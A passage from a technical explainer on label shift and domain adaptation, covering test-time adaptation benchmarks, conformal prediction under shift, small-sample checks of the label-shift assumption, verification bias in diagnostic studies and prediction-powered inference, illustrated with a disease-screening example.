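Adaptation methods train over many passes through the data, and researchers must choose which version of the network to keep. Because target labels are missing in deployment, a realistic choice relies on accuracy on held-out source data. Garg and colleagues compared this with choosing by target labels and found that the difference in accuracy grew as the source and target class proportions moved further apart. Papers that select models with target labels therefore overstate their results most when class proportions shift heavily, which is the setting label-shift corrections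 are meant for.

Selecting a model without target labels is also a problem under covariate shift. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) notes that the closest competing method has no rule for doing so.

### What transfers to deployment

One advantage of simulating the proportions is that all ten versions of a natural pair draw on the same target inputs within each class. If accuracy drops as α gets smaller, the change in proportions is therefore responsible. The effects of changing proportions and changing inputs are harder to separate in records of real moves between hospitals.

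The benchmark changes class proportions and class-conditional inputs independently, but in deployment the two changes often have the same cause. The earlier screening campaign raised prevalence by bringing in mild cases, which made the adjusted count too low. A Dirichlet version of that campaign would have drawn the extra patients from the original mix of mild and severe cases, and the adjusted count would have been right. The rule that restricted tests to people with a symptom also raised both prevalence and the false positive rate. Random draws raise prevalence in some versions and lower it in others, so an average over them is a poor guide to the effect of a policy that always moves prevalence in the same direction.

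The failures seem more likely to carry over than the gains. The conflict between aligned features and changed proportions doesn't depend on why the proportions differ. But the gain of 2 to 10 points depends on a proportion estimate that was good enough on these pairs, and a policy that changes both prevalence and error rates could make that estimate much worse. A closer test would use the natural proportions of each hospital or year, before and after a known policy change, but few of the benchmark's datasets come with that kind of history.

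### Later experiments

Few later studies have tried to control how far the inputs within each class move. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025) did so for small images of digits and objects in *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization*. They drew target class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution and then altered some of the test images. In the milder setting, they applied a slight blur and a brightness change of up to 10%, each with a probability of 30%. In the stronger setting, the probability was 50%, the blur could be heavier and the brightness could change by up to 20%.

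These numbers give an upper bound on ε, which is rarely available. If the two alterations are applied independently, 49% of the images in the milder setting are unchanged, so the total variation distance within each class is at most 0.51. In the stronger setting, it is at most 0.75.

The method penalises overconfident predictions while the classifier trains, then estimates the class weights by maximum likelihood. Over 100 trials per setting, it had a lower mean squared error than the standard maximum-likelihood methods, both under exact label shift and with the altered images. This is encouraging evidence that calibration can help protect against small changes to the inputs. But every class received the same alterations, whereas a look-alike condition or a new referral rule affects some classes more than others.

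Wu and colleagues had considered a natural change instead, from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs in the same ten classes. They judged by eye that the two datasets differ too much for a small ε. They conclude that ordinary label shift is too restrictive and that relaxed label shift still "lacks robust empirical validation in practical scenarios". Many new estimators are not tested beyond exact label shift. For example, Zhang and colleagues tested their incremental method only under exact label shift, on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

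Research on image adaptation continues to combine the two changes. *Contrastive Conditional Alignment based on Label Shift Calibration for Imbalanced Domain Adaptation* improved on SENTRY by 1.9 points on an imbalanced version of Office-Home and by 0.9 points on DomainNet. The gains were larger, up to 4.6 points, on the DomainNet pairs whose class proportions differed most. Every method compared became less accurate as the target grew more imbalanced. SENTRY is a fairly weak baseline, given its low average in RLSbench, so a comparison with a reweighted FixMatch would be more informative.

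Other recent work studies networks that adapt while unlabelled cases arrive. The usual test combines corrupted images with an uneven order of classes. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) used 50,000 images for each of 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise or fog, and varied the order from random to almost sorted by class. Without adaptation, the network was 47.6% accurate.

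| Method | Random order | Almost sorted by class |
|---|---|---|
| T3A | 48.7% | 47.2% |
| FOZO | 49.5% | 48.9% |
| FOA | 50.2% | 49.9% |
| NEO | 51.4% | 51.2% |
| ZOA | 52.8% | 52.1% |
| QuAR, the paper's own method | 54.6% | 54.7% |

Only T3A fell below the unadapted network, and the other losses were under one point. In *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), which used an even more extreme imbalance, SAR² also kept its lead on average over the 15 corruptions. Networks of this kind seem much less fragile than the methods in RLSbench. But the test is also gentler, because a sorted stream changes the class proportions mainly within short stretches and not in the deployment data as a whole.

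A method can be stable without using the new class proportions. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) examined adaptation methods for CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text. When neighbouring images tended to share a class, the methods stayed fairly stable but did not use that information. A label-shift correction does use it, but may estimate the proportions wrongly.

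A more cautious approach is to bound the effect of a shift, as *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) does for prediction sets. Each set should contain the true class with a chosen probability, but a shift can change this probability, called coverage. The true label of a target image is unknown, but the classifier scores every possible label, so the true label's score must lie between the lowest and highest scores. Collecting these two scores over many images gives bounds on the distribution of true-label scores, which in turn give a bound on the average loss of coverage. This last bound holds for any shift, including one with a look-alike condition.

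Such limits can be very wide, so Correia and Louizos also use a tighter pair, found by comparing the scores of random labels with those of labels drawn from the classifier's probabilities. This pair usually enclosed the true distribution in their experiments, but it is not guaranteed to. They reweight the labelled source cases to make the limit as small as possible, and tested this on corrupted images and wildlife photographs, including versions in which the class proportions also changed. The method protects the coverage of prediction sets but does not estimate the class proportions.

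*Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics* (2026) examined whether to adapt at all. Its networks estimate the energy of particles from detector signals, so energy is the label. When only the distribution of energies changed, the unadapted network did as well on the target as on matched data. Adversarial adaptation made it worse because the two datasets differed only in their energies, so the training pushed the network to discard information about energy.

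To decide, the physicists trained a second network to compress and reconstruct source signals, then compared its reconstruction error on the two datasets. The error was the same on the target as on the source when only the energies had changed, and about 20 times as large in two cases where the signals themselves had changed. A simple threshold separates these cases, but each contained only one kind of change. A new kind of event whose signals resemble familiar ones would also leave the error almost unchanged.

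## Checking the assumption with a small labelled sample

With true labels for a few deployment cases, the analyst can compare q(x|y) with p(x|y) directly. Even 20 labels can be enough to tell whether the two differ in cases where unlimited unlabelled data could not show this.

Of the people who test positive in the screening program, 69% have the disease if label shift holds, but only 35% do if prevalence is 10% and false positives have become more common. The program could give a definitive diagnosis to 20 randomly chosen people who tested positive, and reject label shift if nine or fewer have the disease. If the analyst knows the source error rates precisely, this check wrongly rejects label shift 2% of the time and detects the violation 89% of the time. The check works just as well for the look-alike condition.

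Diagnosing only people who tested positive reveals little about missed cases. The program would also see a positive rate of 26% if prevalence were 40% and half of the patients were at an early stage that looks healthy. In that case, 77% of the people who test positive would have the disease, which is hard to distinguish from the 69% expected under label shift with only 20 labels. But 27% of the people who test negative would also have it, compared with 3% under label shift. If the program also diagnoses 20 people who tested negative, and rejects label shift when three or more have the disease, it detects this violation 94% of the time, again with a false alarm rate of 2%.

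### Comparing each class

With labels from both classes, the analyst can compare the sensitivity and false positive rate with their source values. In the breast-mass data from Duke and Emory, the false positive rates of 18 in 42 and 65 in 76 differ by almost five standard errors, which is enough to reject label shift. The sensitivities, 30 in 36 and 26 in 27, differ by only 1.6 standard errors. A change in one class violates the assumption, so the analyst should test every class and correct for the number of tests.

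If the true and false positive rates in the labelled sample match those in the source data, the adjusted count is safe to the precision with which the sample measures those rates. For a method that uses the full scores, the check must compare the score distributions within each class, for example with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

DetectShift, the method in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, compares all the inputs at once. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and splits into two parts:

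change in (x, y) = change in class proportions + average change in x within classes

In the example with three score bands, the total is 0.058. Changes in healthy people's scores contribute 0.038, and prevalence contributes the rest. Under label shift, the within-class part, here 0.038, would be zero.

1. Pool labelled source and target cases, and use some of them to train a classifier that predicts which dataset a case came from, given its inputs and class.
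2. Use this classifier on the remaining cases to estimate the total divergence, then subtract the part due to class proportions.
3. Shuffle the "source" and "target" tags among the diseased cases, and separately among the healthy ones. Recalculate the divergence, and repeat many times.
4. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles with a divergence at least as large as the original.

Shuffling within each class keeps the class proportions fixed, so a change in prevalence can't cause extra false alarms. A poor classifier makes the test less likely to detect a real change, but it doesn't cause extra false alarms. If target labels are scarce, the analyst can train a classifier on the plentiful unlabelled inputs and use its output to summarise each case as a single number.

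DetectShift's test for change within classes correctly found none when images and product reviews were resampled to create label shift. In monthly credit records from Brazil, where the label was whether a person would fall behind on a debt, the estimated change within classes grew from the start of the comparison in 2019, before the pandemic. But these experiments used hundreds or thousands of labelled target cases, so they don't show how well the test works with a few dozen.

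### The cost of measuring new error rates

Measuring the new error rates takes many more labels than detecting a large violation. To estimate a sensitivity s to within d with 95% confidence, the analyst needs about

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / d²

people with the disease. For a sensitivity of 0.80 and a margin of 5 points, this is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246. Nobody knows in advance who has the disease, so at 10% prevalence a random sample must contain about 2,460 people to include 246 patients on average. For a 95% chance of including that many, it needs about 2,700.

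| Margin for a sensitivity of 0.80 | People with the disease | Random sample at 10% prevalence | Random sample at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | 620 | 6,200 |
| 5 points | 246 | 2,460 | 24,600 |
| 3 points | 683 | 6,830 | 68,300 |

When a disease is uncommon, estimating specificity takes fewer labelled people than estimating sensitivity. The 2,460 people include about 2,214 without the disease, enough to estimate a specificity of 90% to within 1.2 points. The sample also gives the prevalence directly, to within 1.2 points, so the program doesn't need an adjusted count for that period. The new error rates are useful mainly for later months, if they don't change again.

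For a rare disease, even detecting a harmful violation takes many labels. At a prevalence of 1%, a rise in the false positive rate from 5% to 6% more than doubled the adjusted count. Detecting that rise with 80% probability requires labels for about 3,900 healthy people.

### Sampling by model score

Choosing cases by their scores can reduce the number that need labels, but the analyst must then reweight the results. Suppose 10,000 people take the screening test when prevalence is 10% and the false positive rate has risen to 19%. Of the 2,600 who test positive, 900 have the disease, and of the 7,400 who test negative, 100 do. The program runs diagnostic tests on 500 people from each group and finds, on average, 173 with the disease among those who screened positive and 6.8 among those who screened negative.

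Pooling the 1,000 people gives a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 60%, but the true values are 90% and 81%. The correct calculation counts each diagnosed person with a positive test as 5.2 people (2,600/500) and each with a negative test as 14.8 (7,400/500). This recovers the correct rates, along with the 900 patients who tested positive and the 100 who tested negative.

The best sample depends on the quantity to be estimated. The last row of the table assumes that 1,400 of the people who test negative have borderline scores, and that these 1,400 include 80 of the 100 missed patients.

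| People diagnosed | Standard error of sensitivity | Standard error of prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 3.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 500 positive, 500 negative | 3.5 points | 0.7 points |
| 170 positive, 400 borderline, 430 low | 2.3 points | 1.0 points |

Diagnosing more people who tested positive helps to estimate prevalence but makes the estimate of sensitivity less certain, because the missed patients are all among the people who tested negative. Even the last design is fragile, because its 430 people with low scores include only one or two patients on average, and each of those patients counts as 14 people in the calculation.

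The same reweighting works when the probability of being labelled varies from case to case. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, weight each labelled case by one divided by that probability. This requires that the probability depend only on recorded inputs and that every kind of case have some chance of being labelled. In their simulations, where the probability ranged from 20% to 80%, the confidence intervals for true and false positive rates contained the actual rates about as often as intended.

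### When mainly flagged cases get a diagnosis

Doctors rarely choose patients for a definitive diagnosis at random. A biopsy is invasive, so they mostly perform it on patients with an abnormal test result. The resulting error is called partial verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients.

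| Imaging result | Patients | Biopsies | Biopsies that found disease | Estimated patients with disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

The biopsied patients alone give a sensitivity of 50 in 55, or 91%, and a specificity of 35 in 60, or 58%. Scaling each row up to all its patients gives a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 91%. An analyst who skipped this correction could conclude that the label-shift assumption had failed when nothing had changed. An adjusted count would give a prevalence of −44% with the uncorrected rates, compared with 23% with the corrected ones.

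If only patients with abnormal images had a biopsy, the calculated sensitivity would be 100% and the specificity 0%. Those biopsies would still show the share of abnormal results that are correct, so they could be used for the first check in this section but not to estimate sensitivity.

The correction depends heavily on a few patients. If biopsies had found disease in one patient with a normal image instead of two, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87% instead of 77%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had a definitive diagnosis and the true AUROC was 0.75. The middle 95% of the corrected AUROCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.86, which is about as uncertain as the estimate from a study of 100 people with complete diagnoses.

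The correction also assumes that doctors decide whom to biopsy based only on the test result. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) compares several methods that rely on this assumption. Its data include a breast cancer study in which only 88 of 900 patients had a biopsy. In the imaging example, doctors may have ordered the 40 biopsies after normal images because those patients had worrying symptoms. If only 2% of the other 360 patients with normal images had the disease, sensitivity would be about 85%, not 57%.

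Using a second method to diagnose the remaining patients can introduce a different bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism in which 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had an angiogram. For the other 74, investigators relied on the absence of later signs of an embolism. If the two methods differ on who has the disease, the estimated error rates can be too high or too low.

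### Labels for reliable prediction sets

A prediction set can contain several plausible classes, and its coverage is the probability that the true class is among them. Overall coverage can be 90% even when coverage for one class is far lower, so a stricter goal is 90% coverage in every class. To reach it, the analyst scores how poorly an input fits each class and includes every class whose score is below that class's threshold. The right threshold for a class is the 90th percentile of its scores among target cases that truly belong to it.

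If label shift holds, the thresholds from the source are still right. Without such an assumption, *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* proves that no method can use unlabelled target data to guarantee coverage in every class without making some sets needlessly large. Suppose 10% of patients have unusual scans, which could show either a rare form of a disease or a harmless condition, and another 10% have the disease with ordinary scans. If the unusual scans show disease, at least 80% of their prediction sets must include "diseased" to reach 90% coverage among all diseased patients. If they show the harmless condition, none of those sets need to include "diseased", but the unlabelled data look identical in both cases.

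A large enough labelled target sample solves the problem, and the study derives the required size. With m labelled cases in a class, the chance that even the highest score lies below the true 90th percentile is 0.9^m. The method must make this chance small enough to be 95% confident about every class at once, which takes 42 labels per class with two classes, 74 with 60 classes and 91 with 345. If a class has fewer labels, the method includes it in every prediction set, which guarantees coverage but gives no information.

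These are minimum numbers. To estimate the thresholds to within ε, the number of labels per class must grow in proportion to log(K)/ε², where K is the number of classes. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many labels. The study proves that no method can improve on this rate when the number of labels per class is fixed in advance.

Random sampling increases the number of labels needed, as it does for sensitivity. In a simulation with 345 classes, where some classes were ten times as common as others, the researchers drew 31,395 labels, enough for 91 per class if spread evenly. On average, 59% of the classes still had too few.

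They also tested source thresholds on real and artificial shifts, aiming for 90% coverage. The table compares one threshold for all classes with a separate threshold for each.

| Change from source to target | Classes | Overall coverage, one threshold | Weakest class, one threshold | Weakest class, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New people performing actions | 60 | 88.1% | 69.9% | 77.2% |
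| New camera angle | 60 | 92.4% | 80.3% | 87.5% |
| New motion sensor | 5 | 50.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Noise added to photographs | 100 | 83.8% | 38.7% | 66.9% |
| Clip art to photographs | 65 | 98.1% | 19.2% | 86.4% |
| Sketches to photographs | 345 | 97.2% | 45.6% | 61.7% |

Under label shift, separate thresholds would cover close to 90% of every class. In a simulation of pure label shift, coverage for the weakest class was about 89%. The much lower figures for the new sensor and the sketches therefore indicate that the scores changed within classes. Overall coverage can hide this completely, as it did for the sketches, where it was 97.2%.

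Replacing source thresholds with target ones can lower coverage when there are few target labels. For new people performing actions, average coverage in the weakest tenth of classes was 79.3% with source thresholds and 75.7% with target thresholds set from 19 labels per class. Target thresholds matched the source thresholds at about 42 labels per class. With 79 labels per class, thresholds with the 95% guarantee produced prediction sets 4.4 times as large as ordinary target thresholds did. With 149 labels per class, the sets were still 2.3 times as large.

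### Combining target labels with the adjusted count

With only 10 to 50 target labels, the labelled share of positives is a noisy estimate of prevalence. Vaz and colleagues therefore combine it with the ratio estimator, their score-based version of the adjusted count:

combined estimate = w × ratio estimate + (1 − w) × labelled share

The best weight for the ratio estimate is w = M_L / (M_L + M_R), where M_L and M_R are the mean squared errors of the labelled share and the ratio estimate. In experiments with resampled data, where label shift held, the combined estimator did about as well as the better of the two when one was much more accurate. When the two were similarly accurate, combining them reduced the error by about 30%.

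The formula for M_R accounts for sampling error but not bias, because it assumes that the score distribution within each class stays the same. Suppose the screening program has 300 labelled source cases (half of them diseased), many unlabelled target cases, and labels for 50 randomly chosen target cases. The true prevalence is 10%, but the adjusted count gives 20% because of the extra false positives. Its calculated standard error is 2.5 points, compared with 4.2 for the diseased share of the 50 labelled cases, so the adjusted count gets a weight of 74%. If the diseased share is exactly 10%, the combined estimate is 17.4%, with a 95% interval of about 13% to 22%, which excludes the true prevalence.

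More target labels reduce this bias by giving the labelled share more weight, but more source labels increase it, because they lower the calculated error of the adjusted count, and so give it more weight, without correcting its bias. An analyst should therefore compare the two estimates before combining them. Here they differ by 10 points with a standard error of 4.9, which is borderline evidence against label shift.

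Zou and colleagues offer a safer way to use the unlabelled cases. Their estimator, called prediction-powered inference, corrects the labelled sample for having an unrepresentative mix of predictions:

estimate = labelled estimate + ω × (prediction-based estimate on all cases − prediction-based estimate on labelled cases)

If 30% of the 50 labelled people tested positive, compared with 26% of everyone, the sample probably contains too many patients, and the correction lowers the estimate. The data determine ω. If the sample is random, the correction doesn't rely on source error rates, so it remains valid even if the label-shift assumption fails. In this example, the correction reduces the standard error of the prevalence estimate only modestly, from 4.2 to about 3.7 points, but it doesn't pull the estimate towards 20%.

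### Auditing where a classifier fails

A small labelled sample can also help find the cases where an old classifier has become unreliable. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses part of the target sample to train an audit model that predicts whether the classifier is right, and the rest to calibrate the prediction sets. With two classes, the audit model's output directly gives a new probability. If the classifier predicts a tumour and the audit model gives that prediction a 70% chance of being right, the new probability of a tumour is 70%.

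They tested this on Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node images, with a classifier trained at one hospital. In the target data, 90% of the images came from that hospital and 10% from another. With 200 to 2,000 target labels, all methods reached 90% coverage overall, but ordinary prediction sets too often missed the true class where the classifier was unreliable. The audited sets improved coverage there and were about as small on average. Retraining the classifier on the same labels produced larger sets that didn't separate reliable from unreliable cases.

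Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a good audit model is hard to train with very few labels, especially since some must be kept for calibration. Some images are hard to classify at any hospital, so low predicted reliability is not evidence of a shift. To find out whether the label-shift assumption has failed for a group of images with low predicted reliability, the analyst still has to compare the group's error rates within each class with those for similar source cases.
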